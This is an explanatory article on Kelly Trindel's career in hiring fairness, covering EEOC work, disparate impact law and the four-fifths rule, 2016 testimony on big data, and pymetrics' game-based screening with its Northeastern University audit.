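# Kelly Trindel's career in AI hiring fairness: EEOC, pymetrics and Workday

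## Psychology training, the EEOC and the rules on hiring tests

Kelly Trindel is an experimental psychologist who works on discrimination in hiring, particularly on how to tell whether a test or software unfairly screens out some groups of applicants. From 2010 Trindel analyzed data for investigations at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, and became chief analyst in its research office. In 2018 Trindel moved to pymetrics, a start-up that assessed job applicants with computer games. Trindel later led responsible AI at Workday, which makes software that employers use to hire and manage staff.

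Trindel trained in research methods rather than law or computing. According to the EEOC's staff biography, *Kelly Trindel, PhD* (2016), Trindel earned a PhD in experimental psychology at the University of Texas at Arlington, taught research methods and statistics as a professor of research psychology, and worked as a program statistician, overseeing data collection and analysis for graduate students and faculty. Trindel had also published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* and the *Encyclopedia of Social Psychology*, though the biography gives no titles. While at the EEOC, Trindel taught part-time, with courses that included psychological testing and industrial-organizational (I-O) psychology, the study of people at work. I-O psychologists design and check hiring tests, and the federal rules on such tests use many of the field's terms.

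### Casework at the EEOC

Trindel's Office of Research, Information and Planning ran the agency's workforce surveys and supplied investigators with research and statistics. Many complaints to the EEOC concern one decision about one worker, but a systemic investigation examines a policy or pattern that may affect a whole class of people across a company or an industry. Individual testimony rarely settles such an investigation, so it also needs what the biography calls "analytic support", which roughly means obtaining the applicant records, calculating what share of each group passed each stage, and judging whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

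The agency also had data from the EEO-1, a form that companies with at least 100 employees have had to file every year since 1966. They report the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in each of ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). An analyst can use the form to compare one employer's workforce with those of similar firms, but it covers only employees, not applicants. In July 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement.

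Trindel specialized in screens based on credit history and criminal records, and in "people analytics", the use of large data sets and machine learning to make decisions about staff. Studying credit and criminal-record checks is good training for the later work on algorithms. An employer that rejects everyone with a conviction treats all applicants by the same rule, but the rule excludes more of a group in which convictions are more common. The analyst then has to find out how large the difference is and whether a record predicts job performance. Trindel still listed the link between credit history and job performance among ideas for research in *People Analytics & Employment Selection*, the slides for a 2018 conference tutorial. The EEOC issued guidance on criminal records in 2012 and rescinded it on October 28, 2026.

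The biography lists no individual cases, so Trindel's part in particular investigations is hard to trace. It also gives no start date for the chief analyst post, but Trindel held the title by October 13, 2016, when testifying to the commissioners about big data in hiring.

The EEOC's inspector general hired a consultancy, Elder Research, whose staff held 26 meetings at headquarters and two district offices between November 2017 and February 2018, about when Trindel left. Its *Evaluation of the EEOC's Data Analytics Activities* (2018) rated the analysis done for particular cases as adequate, but that rating is fairly tentative because the reviewers relied mostly on interviews and did not examine the underlying data in depth. They also found no agency-wide analytics team, and little awareness among staff of the difference between reporting figures and predicting from them. The EEOC set up an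 Office of Enterprise Data and Analytics the same year, according to *Kimberly Essary*, a profile of the agency's deputy chief data officer. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual survey, reports that the agency has since eliminated the roles of many of its statisticians and labor economists.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and Griggs

The law behind this work is Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers divide violations into two kinds. Disparate treatment is intentional. In a later chapter, Trindel and two founders of hiring-technology companies, Polli and Glazebrook, give the example of a recruiter who discards a résumé because the name suggests a Black applicant. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, needs no intent. It occurs when a neutral-looking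 practice screens out one protected group much more than another and the employer cannot justify the practice.

The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). After Title VII passed, Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma and minimum scores on two written tests for work in any department except its lowest-paying one. Although the lower courts found no intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and neither was significantly related to success in the job.

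Trindel and the co-authors recount that 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed the tests. Among men, 34% of whites and 12% of Blacks had a high school diploma. The Court took the diploma rates from the 1960 census for North Carolina, and the pass rates from an EEOC decision in another matter, about a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, so neither pair of figures describes Duke Power's own applicants. Gaps that wide didn't require a precise threshold, and *Griggs* left open the harder question of how small a gap could be and still count.

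### The four-fifths rule

On August 25, 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice published *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under these Uniform Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has shown that it is valid, meaning that it measures or predicts something that matters for the job.

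To detect adverse impact, an analyst computes each group's selection rate, the number selected divided by the number who applied. The analyst then divides the lowest rate by the highest to get the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact. In an example from *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC's guidance on hiring algorithms, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass a personality test scored by an algorithm. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.50.

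Applied retroactively to *Griggs*, the same calculation gives 6/58, or about 0.10, for the tests and 12/34, or about 0.35, for the diplomas, both far below the 0.8 threshold. A less obvious case would be an employer that selects 30% of one group and 40% of another. The gap is only ten percentage points, but the ratio is 0.75, so the procedure fails.

Whether that failure could easily be due to chance depends on how many people applied, which the ratio does not show. The cases below are invented. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one shown if both groups had the same chance of selection, calculated with a standard test for comparing two proportions.

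| Lower group selected | Higher group selected | Impact ratio | Probability by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 0.75 | about 35% |
| 120 of 400 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.75 | about 0.3% |
| 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 0.90 | about 0.2% |

The employer in the top row fails the four-fifths rule even though chance could easily explain its gap in selection rates, while the employer in the bottom row passes with a gap that chance almost certainly does not explain.

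The agencies wrote exceptions for both problems into the Guidelines. A ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged a group from applying. In the 2018 tutorial, Trindel put the threshold for statistical significance at the usual 5%. Practical significance is more a matter of judgment. In the bottom row, equal rates would have meant selecting 100 more people from the group with the lower rate, and most observers would probably consider that difference practically significant.

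In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that it might not accept compliance with the rule as proof that a hiring procedure is lawful. It suggested that employers ask software vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on statistical significance. The answer matters because an employer can be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor gave wrong assurances about it. Pymetrics, a vendor, had built the four-fifths rule into its own checks some years before the guidance.

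Employers with more than 100 employees should also check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the labor force. They check the whole selection process first and, if it has an adverse impact, find which step is responsible.

### Three ways to justify a test

An employer whose test has an adverse impact can still defend it by showing that it is valid. The Guidelines recognize three kinds of evidence.

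An employer establishes criterion-related validity statistically, by showing that test scores correlate with some measure of job performance. It can test applicants and later assess the performance of those it hires, or test current staff and compare their scores with ratings they already have. The method is only as good as the performance measure, because a test that accurately predicts a biased rating will still have high criterion-related validity. Trindel's slides include a warning that such measures can be biased, with absenteeism as the example.

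A test has content validity when it samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. The employer supports it by studying the job and showing that the test represents important parts of it. Construct validity is the most theoretical of the three. The employer needs evidence that the test measures an underlying trait, such as conscientiousness, rather than something else, and that the trait matters for the job.

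The Guidelines require a lot of paperwork. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion hostile to the Guidelines from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The department's lawyers argue that the typical employer cannot make sense of these requirements. SIOP (2025), the professional society of I-O psychologists, defends the framework, arguing that without it "merit" can mean whatever an individual manager thinks it means. The society also cites research in which well-validated selection raised productivity by 20–50%. The argument about managers seems stronger, because the productivity figure supports good tests rather than the Guidelines themselves. An employer could go on validating its tests without the Guidelines,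 and SIOP's members earn money from validation.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

A valid test can still be unlawful under Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the law in 1991, partly to undo a 1989 Supreme Court decision that had made these cases harder to win. In a lawsuit, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that it refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a method that would work as well with less adverse impact.

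Finding an alternative to a paper test usually meant buying or writing another one, but software makes the search much easier. The EEOC pointed out in 2023 that developing an algorithm may produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer could be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory version it had considered.

But an employer that changes a test because of its results by race is taking race into account, which can be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In 2023 the EEOC said that employers may generally adjust a tool while developing it and change their practices for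 the future. On that reading, timing matters a great deal, because reworking a test before anyone's job depends on it is different from cancelling scores people have already earned.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes *Ricci* much further. Its lawyers reason that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to manage their hiring numbers by race, which the Constitution forbids the government to encourage. They would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose probable intent to discriminate. They would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices. The worry about incentives is fair, as New Haven's conduct shows. The presumption is harder to reconcile with the 1991 law, which requires employers to demonstrate job-relatedness. Charlotte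 Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), where she argues that the test for any screening device, including résumé-scoring software, is still whether it measures what the job requires.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law and is dismantling the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC removed its AI documents from its website on January 27, 2025 (Cullen, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, 2025), including the 2023 guidance on algorithms (Cooley, *Gone but Not Forgotten*, 2025). That guidance never had the force of law, so its removal changed no one's legal duties. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that September the EEOC told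 its field offices to close charges based on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department released its opinion against the Guidelines on June 9, 2026. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that tests be job-related. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* ended that department's version, which covered federal contractors, on October 26. By October, the EEOC's proposal to rescind its own version had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII has not changed, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. Workers can therefore still sue over a hiring algorithm without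 the EEOC's help, at least for now. The Supreme Court's ruling in a pending disparate-impact case may affect employment law too, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October.

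## Warnings about big data in hiring, 2016 to 2018

On the afternoon of October 13, 2016, the EEOC's commissioners heard from seven experts about big data in employment. One was Trindel, whom the EEOC listed in its meeting notice as the agency's chief analyst. Trindel's office supplied the statistics for the EEOC's investigations. Later company biographies leave out that Trindel spoke as the agency's chief analyst. Workday writes only that Trindel had "testified to" the EEOC, so a reader would probably picture an outside expert. The testimony did not set agency policy, and Lotito, Schuman and Jackson wrote in *Littler’s Marko Mrkonich Testifies at EEOC Meeting on Implications of Big Data* that the commission gave no sign that it planned to issue guidance.

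### How a model learns from current staff

Trindel (2016), in *Written Testimony of Kelly Trindel*, defined big data by its sources and uses rather than its size. In this sense, big data combines ordinary personnel records, such as appraisals, attendance and pay, with outside data, which may come from public records, social media, sensors, browsing histories or phones. Employers then use software to find, sort and score people from the combined data. A firm with a few hundred staff can therefore be using big data. Applicants may never find out that something like their choice of web browser counted toward a score, whereas they would know if they had taken a written test.

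Trindel traced the method to marketing. Analysts at Target, the retail chain, studied the past purchases of women with baby-shower registries and found that women in early pregnancy bought more of certain toiletries and vitamins. They could then score other shoppers and send advertisements to those who were probably pregnant. A hiring model works similarly. The analyst takes records of current or former employees, chooses an outcome that stands for success, and has the software find characteristics associated with it. The employer then looks for those characteristics in applicants, or in people who have not applied. The employer can also use the method to identify employees likely to quit, miss work or have accidents.

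Unlike pregnancy, the outcome in the Target analogy, job success has no single definition. It can mean output, length of service, a manager's rating or "culture fit", and in Trindel's account the programmer chooses which. Trindel's main warning was about the training data, which come from the experience of past employees and the people who made decisions about them. The model is therefore, in effect, "a high-tech way of replicating past behavior". If a firm discriminated in the past, the model's recommendations will discriminate too. Trindel added that even if the firm never discriminated, the model will repeat a history of hiring only certain kinds of people.

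Michael Housman, a workforce scientist at hiQ Labs, made the opposing case to the commissioners. According to Lotito and colleagues, he argued that recruiters already favor people like themselves, and that an algorithm can avoid this by relying on factors that correlate with performance. Employers could also have analysts build models to widen opportunity. The comparison with human recruiters is fair, and Trindel's claim that a model "will" repeat past bias is too strong if its builders correct for it. But a correlation with performance offers little protection when performance is measured by ratings from managers who also favor people like themselves.

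In *Ensuring a Future That Advances Equity in Algorithmic Employment Decisions* (2020), Jenny Yang, who chaired the EEOC at the time of the 2016 meeting, gave Congress a real example from Amazon. The company had tried to build a tool to pick out the best résumés for technical jobs. The models learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and came to penalize phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The argument was still in use at the EEOC in April 2021, when Commissioner Keith Sonderling told lawyers that an algorithm modeled only on a company's current workforce may replicate the status quo. He cited the agency's chief analyst, whom HR Dive's *Adopting AI?* (2021) does not name.

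Trindel gave the hypothetical example of a Silicon Valley company that wants software to find people who "fit the culture". Most of its staff are young, single, white or Asian-American men. The model might learn that successful employees stay at work very late, prefer free dry cleaning, snacks and a Friday happy hour to child care and health insurance, and walk or cycle to work rather than own a car. A screen based on these traits would not use race, sex or age directly, but it is likely to exclude women, older workers and people of other races. Trindel thought it would probably limit the firm's growth as well. The company could defend the screen by showing that it predicts managers' ratings of culture fit, but it would still have to explain why liking happy hours matters to the job.

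### Stand-ins for disability and race

The testimony's next example concerned disability, which is covered by the Americans with Disabilities Act rather than Title VII. Trindel cited research that associated social media use with depression among young adults in the US. Suppose a model finds that people who post at certain hours of the night are absent more often, and gives an employee who has recently posted at those hours a high "absenteeism risk" score. At the next performance review, the manager sees that score beside a "flight risk" score, which estimates how likely the employee is to leave, and offers a bonus or training to someone else.

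In this example, nobody has asked about the employee's health. In remarks quoted by Lotito and colleagues, Trindel told the commissioners that such a profile "need not be tagged as 'disability'" and might seem to rest on financial, consumer or social media behavior. A four-fifths check would also miss the problem, because it compares groups by race, sex and ethnicity. The evidence for this example is thin, however. Trindel cited a link between depression and social media use, but the example depends on when people post. A model could plausibly go wrong this way, but Trindel offered no case in which one had.

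Trindel used distance from work to illustrate the difference between correlation and cause. A model may find that employees who live far away perform worse, but the distance itself is unlikely to be the reason. A long commute might force people to leave early, or the stress might lower the quality of their work. Trindel wanted the employer or vendor to identify the cause through theory-driven research before using distance to assess applicants. The employer could then select on a factor that affects the work and offer flexible arrangements to people with long commutes.

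Distance can also stand in for race. Yang made the same point in 2020, noting that people who live closer to work tend to stay longer in the job, but that segregation has made zip codes a well-known proxy for race. In a hypothetical city, 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants live within five miles of the office. An employer that accepts everyone inside that radius and nobody outside it would have an impact ratio of 0.60, below the 0.80 threshold, even if it had no data on applicants' race.

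It is less clear that the law requires a causal explanation. Criterion-related validity is itself a correlation between test scores and performance. Tonowski (2018), in *On the Legal Front*, a column of personal views by another EEOC employee, observes that inferring cause from any observational study is tenuous, but that this has not been an insurmountable obstacle for either side in court. Tonowski also cites official answers to questions about the Uniform Guidelines, which allow employers to use absenteeism, lateness or turnover as outcome measures without a full job analysis if those behaviors matter in the particular job. Tonowski thinks this largely defeats the causation argument. That seems too quick, because the provision covers which outcomes an employer may predict and leaves open whether distance is an acceptable way to predict them. Still, it is safer to read Trindel's advice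 as good practice than as a statement of what courts require.

### Who has to check the software

Trindel said employers were responsible for understanding the tests they buy, finding out whether those tests have an adverse impact and, if so, keeping evidence of validity. They should also ask whether they could reduce the impact by using the tool differently or choosing another one. Trindel warned them not to "trust the math", partly because many of the people building these products had come from marketing and might not know discrimination law.

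This is hard for a company that buys its hiring software from a vendor. According to HR Dive, Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers, warned that the vendor may treat the workings of its algorithm as a trade secret, which would leave the employer with no way to prove in court that the tool was valid.

Others differed over how much the EEOC should do. Marko Mrkonich, a lawyer from the firm Littler who also testified, argued that "outdated legal tests and standards" should not hold back responsible developers. CDT's *Big data and employment* (2016), a letter from a nonprofit that works on digital privacy, urged the EEOC to do some of the scrutinizing itself. By November 2019 the EEOC had at least two open investigations into charges that algorithms discriminated in recruitment, according to a Bloomberg report that Yang cites.

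The American Civil Liberties Union (2016) noted in its letter that the meeting had not dealt at length with targeted job advertisements, which employers can show to some people and not others. This omission matters for Trindel's advice because an impact ratio normally counts only people who applied. Trindel had described employers searching social media for people who resemble an ideal candidate and inviting them to apply. If such a search passes over most women, the employer's later tests could still all have perfect impact ratios.

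In the testimony, Trindel also predicted that AI would affect every important decision in people's work and personal lives within five to ten years, or by October 2026 at the latest. This was roughly right for hiring, and by early 2020 Yang could already name Unilever, Hilton and Delta as users of predictive hiring tools. But "every important decision" was too strong, since plenty of employers still make some important decisions without AI. Trindel also repeated predictions that software would take over 25% of job tasks and that there would be 13.6 million new jobs for people who know how to work with AI tools. The jobs figure is hard to check now that so many ordinary office jobs involve such tools.

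### The EEOC task force

Workday says Trindel followed up the testimony by organizing and leading an internal EEOC task force on AI before leaving the agency in 2018. In a later biography, Workday calls it one of the government's first task forces on "ethical AI".

No public EEOC record appears to confirm that Trindel led such a group. The nearest match is an internal working group to study big data in the workplace, which Yang announced at the 2016 meeting. *EEOC Convenes Meeting to Discuss Big Data Analytics*, an account by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports the announcement but does not name a leader. When the EEOC (2021) launched an initiative on AI, it cited the 2016 meeting and recent training for investigators as its earlier work. It did not mention a task force, and it planned to set up a new internal working group.

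Workday is probably referring to Yang's group, and the chief analyst would have been an obvious person to run it. But there is no sign of what the group produced, and Workday is the only source for the claim that it was among the government's first.

### The 2018 tutorial

Trindel left the EEOC for pymetrics in 2018 and soon after gave a tutorial, *People Analytics & Employment Selection*, at that year's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a research meeting about automated decisions and their effects on people. The title slide lists Trindel as "formerly" chief analyst at the EEOC and "newly" head of I-O science and diversity analytics at pymetrics.

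The slides contain a list headed "The Promise" and another headed "The Danger". Under the first, Trindel suggested that software could test itself for adverse impact, search for less discriminatory alternatives, and remove bias while keeping the information that predicts performance. For example, suppose one version of a model has a correlation of 0.30 with job performance and an impact ratio of 0.70, while another has a correlation of 0.29 and a ratio of 0.88. The second version predicts performance almost as well and passes the four-fifths rule.

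Trindel also listed built-in criterion validity as an advantage. Developers train a model to predict a measure of performance, then cross-validate it by checking its predictions on employees whose records they held back from training. The corresponding danger is that they often skip the traditional job analysis and have no evidence of content or construct validity. They may know that a score predicts a rating without knowing what the score measures or why the job requires it.

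Large data sets make this worse. Tonowski points out that the standard in the Uniform Guidelines is statistical significance at the 5% level, which even a tiny effect can reach in a big enough sample. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 is just significant, although it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance.

The other dangers listed largely repeat the 2016 testimony. Algorithms copy earlier decisions, and homogeneous training data tends to produce more homogeneity. Data scientists often lack training in fairness or job-relatedness, and they optimize only for accuracy. Trindel still distinguished predicting an outcome from explaining it, and proposed research on how to combine the two.

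Trindel observed that the Uniform Guidelines were 40 years old and that the agencies had not written them with machine learning in mind. The slides attribute the stronger claim, that the Guidelines cannot handle newer techniques, only to "some". Tonowski gives an example of the difficulty. Under the official answers, an employer that has looked for alternatives during its validity study need not look again until it is time for a new study. That makes sense for a printed test, but some models adjust themselves continually and may apply different rules to each new group of applicants. Trindel expected regulators to issue new guidance at some point and courts to fill in the rest. The EEOC issued guidance on hiring algorithms in 2023 but withdrew it less than two years later.

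The biggest change from 2016 was in what Trindel expected of the software. In the testimony, Trindel said that employers deserved praise if their tools promoted objectivity and equal opportunity, but the discussion of opportunities and concerns was mostly about concerns. By 2018, Trindel thought the tool itself could do much of the checking and treated fairness as something to optimize alongside accuracy. The audience may explain part of the shift, since researchers at a technical conference, unlike the commissioners, could build such checks. Trindel's new job may also explain some of it. The slides list "games" that measure fitness for a job among the new hiring tools, and pymetrics sold games of that kind.

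## Building and auditing hiring models at pymetrics

Pymetrics, a start-up founded in 2013, screened job applicants for employers before interviews. Applicants played short computer games, software compared their play with that of the employer's best staff, and the employer received a recommendation on each applicant. Trindel was head of I-O science and diversity analytics. As the title suggests, the role combined gathering evidence that a test suits the job with measuring gaps between groups. It is unclear how much of the company's method Trindel designed.

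### From games to a recommendation

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper that Trindel co-wrote with Wilson, Ghosh and others, gives the fullest public account of the method. Pymetrics adapted its twelve core games from published psychology experiments. Players could not win or lose the games, which were meant to reveal traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics turned each player's results into a list of numbers, called features, and its models used 64 of them.

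For each new job, a pymetrics analyst asked the client what the work involved and how the client measured performance. The client then had current employees play the games and gave pymetrics its performance data on those employees. Pymetrics put together three sets of players.

| Data set | Who was in it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In group | Usually 50–100 high-performing employees of the client | Training the model |
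| Out group | Players from pymetrics' database, sampled to resemble likely applicants | Training the model |
| Bias group | Usually over 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their sex and race, with each group equally represented | Testing for adverse impact |

The model was a support vector machine, a standard method for telling two groups apart. It treats each player as a point whose position depends on the 64 features, and looks for the boundary that best separates the in group from the out group, with as wide a margin as possible. In the simplest version, each feature gets a weight, and an applicant's score is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A high score means the applicant plays more like the client's best employees than like the out group.

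Pymetrics then ran the model on the bias group. By default, players at or above the 70th percentile counted as "Highly Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th as "Recommended", and the rest as "Not Recommended". The impact ratio had to reach 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, at both cut-offs. If a model failed, pymetrics looked for the features responsible, removed them or reduced their weight, and tested again.

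For example, suppose a first version puts 33% of white players and 24% of Black players above the 70th percentile cut-off. The ratio is 0.73, so that version fails. Without one of the features, the figures become 31% and 27%, and the ratio rises to 0.87. The new version still has to pass at the 50th percentile, and it may be slightly worse at recognizing the client's high performers.

Testing at two cut-offs makes sense because the same gap in scores gives a lower ratio of pass rates when the cut-off is stricter. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation below the other's. A cut-off that passes 50% of the higher group passes about 42% of the lower one, for a ratio of 0.84. If it passes only 30% of the higher group, the ratio falls to 0.78, and at 10% to about 0.69. A client that interviewed only the top-scoring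 10% of candidates would therefore need a separate test.

Pymetrics deployed the best-performing model that passed. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by the auditors Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes company documents stating that the data scientist chose the less biased of two models if they predicted equally well. If no model passed, the analyst went back to the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples. Pymetrics also said that it tested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

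The company published its adverse-impact tests as a free tool called audit-AI, so anyone could check how it calculated fairness and use the tool to compare pass rates in their own data. Outsiders could not check whether pymetrics' models were fair, because the company kept the code that built them secret.

### The case Trindel made for it

In the 2020 chapter with Frida Polli, the co-founder and chief executive of pymetrics, and Kate Glazebrook of the hiring company Applied, Trindel argued that the fair comparison was with ordinary hiring. They cited an experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more interview requests than equally good résumés with Black-sounding names. They also cited a review that found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants since the late 1980s.

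They concede that a tool modeled on mostly white and male staff needs correcting, but argue that developers can remove such biases from software, while nobody can remove them from a résumé reviewer's brain. A pymetrics sales document (2023) makes the claim more bluntly: "Unlike humans, AI can be de-biased."

The chapter's other example, Applied, weakens this contrast. Applied hid candidates' personal details and had several people independently score their answers to work-related questions. This gave scorers less information that could trigger their biases, though it didn't remove the biases themselves. An employer could therefore improve on traditional résumé screening without using a predictive model.

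The chapter's legal argument is stronger. The chapter describes the repeated testing and removal of features as a technology-enabled search for the "least discriminatory alternative". An employer can lose a Title VII case by refusing such an alternative, and a vendor that compares many versions of a model before deployment does much of the search in advance.

Trindel wrote about the law again in *Fairness in Algorithmic Employment Selection* (2021), a long article with Sara Kassir, a policy analyst at pymetrics, and Jason Bent. The article discusses Title VII's three-step analysis of disparate impact and how interpretations of each step have varied since *Griggs*. In the abstract, they also warn about employers that continually select very similar people, whether a human or a test does the screening.

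Bent had discussed a related limit in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020). A city would violate Title VII if it counted the written part of an exam as 75% of a white candidate's score but only 25% of a nonwhite candidate's. Since 1991, the law has banned adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race. Pymetrics avoided that violation by using one formula for every applicant to a given job, but it did use results by race to choose the formula. The EEOC's 2023 guidance would probably have allowed this during development, though the Justice Department was much more suspicious of such choices in its 2026 opinion.

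### What the Northeastern auditors did

In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for an audit of its code, which a team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson carried out that summer. Wilson and colleagues call it a cooperative audit, because the company gave outsiders access to its code, data and staff. Their questions were:

1. Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
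2. Did the models use demographic data as an input?
3. Could someone get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the training data?
4. Did pymetrics have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Did assumptions made in preparing the data undermine the tests?

Pymetrics gave the auditors eight notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that its data scientists used for new clients. Pymetrics picked five at random from recent work and added another from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the adverse-impact tests. The last came with the full data for a completed project, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They later watched a pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model, to check that the company worked the way the notebooks showed.

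The company paid through a grant to the university, which received all the money before the team delivered its findings. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. They could publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems, but they could not publish its code, data or internal manuals. Wilson also agreed not to work for a competitor. The auditors posted the contract and budget on a web page, *Algorithm Audits*, with a final report they wrote without the company. At pymetrics' request, they blacked out the report's section on model training.

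Trindel co-wrote the later conference paper with seven others, three of them also pymetrics employees. According to the paper, the company contributed to its background, design and discussion, but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

### What they found

The code calculated the impact ratio correctly for the seven groups it covered, two defined by sex and five by race or ethnicity. The training data contained no demographic information and no obvious stand-ins such as zip codes. The code used demographic information only after training, to test the models.

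The auditors considered how a dishonest client might get a biased model through. The client could supply employees from only one demographic group, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 people. The auditors tried manipulating the in group, but the tests caught every biased model. In some cases the search for better features corrected the problem, and in others it found no acceptable model.

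The safeguards against pymetrics' own staff were weaker. The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model, and the system that received the model did not test it again. Instead, the data scientist had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed along with the notebook. The auditors judged this reasonable because releasing a biased model on purpose would take two people. An automatic block would have been a sensible addition, especially since a reviewer in a hurry could miss a skipped test.

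The fifth question led to the most detailed statistical work. Pymetrics replaced players' missing results with the median for all players. Some groups had more missing data than others, and men and women differed significantly on 19 of the 64 features, so the median could represent one group better than another. The auditors filled the gaps in the bias group with several other methods and retested pymetrics' chosen model. It still passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so the missing data had no substantive effect on compliance.

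The auditors had less evidence about whether the bias group resembled real applicants. Pymetrics gave them figures showing that its players came from 191 countries, and an internal study of four clients, which suggested that people were more willing to reveal their demographics to pymetrics than to employers. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring, but they could not check the group's makeup directly.

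### What the audit left out

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to a long list of exclusions. Most basically, they did not examine whether the games measured anything useful or predicted job performance, because they said that as computer scientists they were not qualified to do so. Pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and they urged the company to publish the results. Without those results, an outsider could know that a model passed similar shares of each group, but not whether it picked good workers.

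The auditors had also agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness and not to test combined groups such as Black women. A model can meet the rule for sex and for race separately and still fall short for a combined group. For example, suppose a model passes 36% of Black women, 52% of Black men, 52% of white women and 50% of white men, and the four groups are the same size. Women pass at 44% and men at 51%, a ratio of 0.86, and the ratio by race is the same. Both ratios are above the required 0.8, but Black women pass at only 0.69 times the rate of Black men.

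According to the paper, pymetrics was interested in testing such combinations but saw a risk of being sued if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognize. That risk complicates the choice between models, but it would not have prevented the auditors from reporting the figures.

Finally, the audit did not cover versions of the process that pymetrics customized for particular clients, or its annual checks on deployed models.

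### Critics and defenders

Alex Engler, in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, was fairly positive about the audit, calling it "much more thorough" than one of HireVue, a competitor whose auditor had looked only at documents about a single assessment. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) likewise found that vendors used the word "audit" for very different exercises. Engler's main complaint was that the Northeastern team did not disclose specific bias statistics for finished models. The team's paper does chart the impact ratio for the model they studied most closely, but readers cannot tell whether the others passed narrowly or easily.

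Engler also proposed standards that this audit would not fully meet. He wanted auditors to examine combined groups and, as a rule, not to assume that a company was acting in good faith. Wilson's team assumed that pymetrics had given them representative material, though the live demonstration was a partial check on this.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, were much harsher. They used the paper as their main example of conflicted research at the conference, where Trindel had given the 2018 tutorial. They objected that pymetrics had paid for the audit and limited its scope, and that half of the paper's authors, including the chief executive, worked for the company. Wilson also sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. They doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had been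 bad, and complained that pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited". As evidence, they cited a company blog post by Trindel about inviting outside experts into the codebase. They dated the post to May 2020, before the audit took place, so either the date is wrong or the post could not have reported the audit's outcome.

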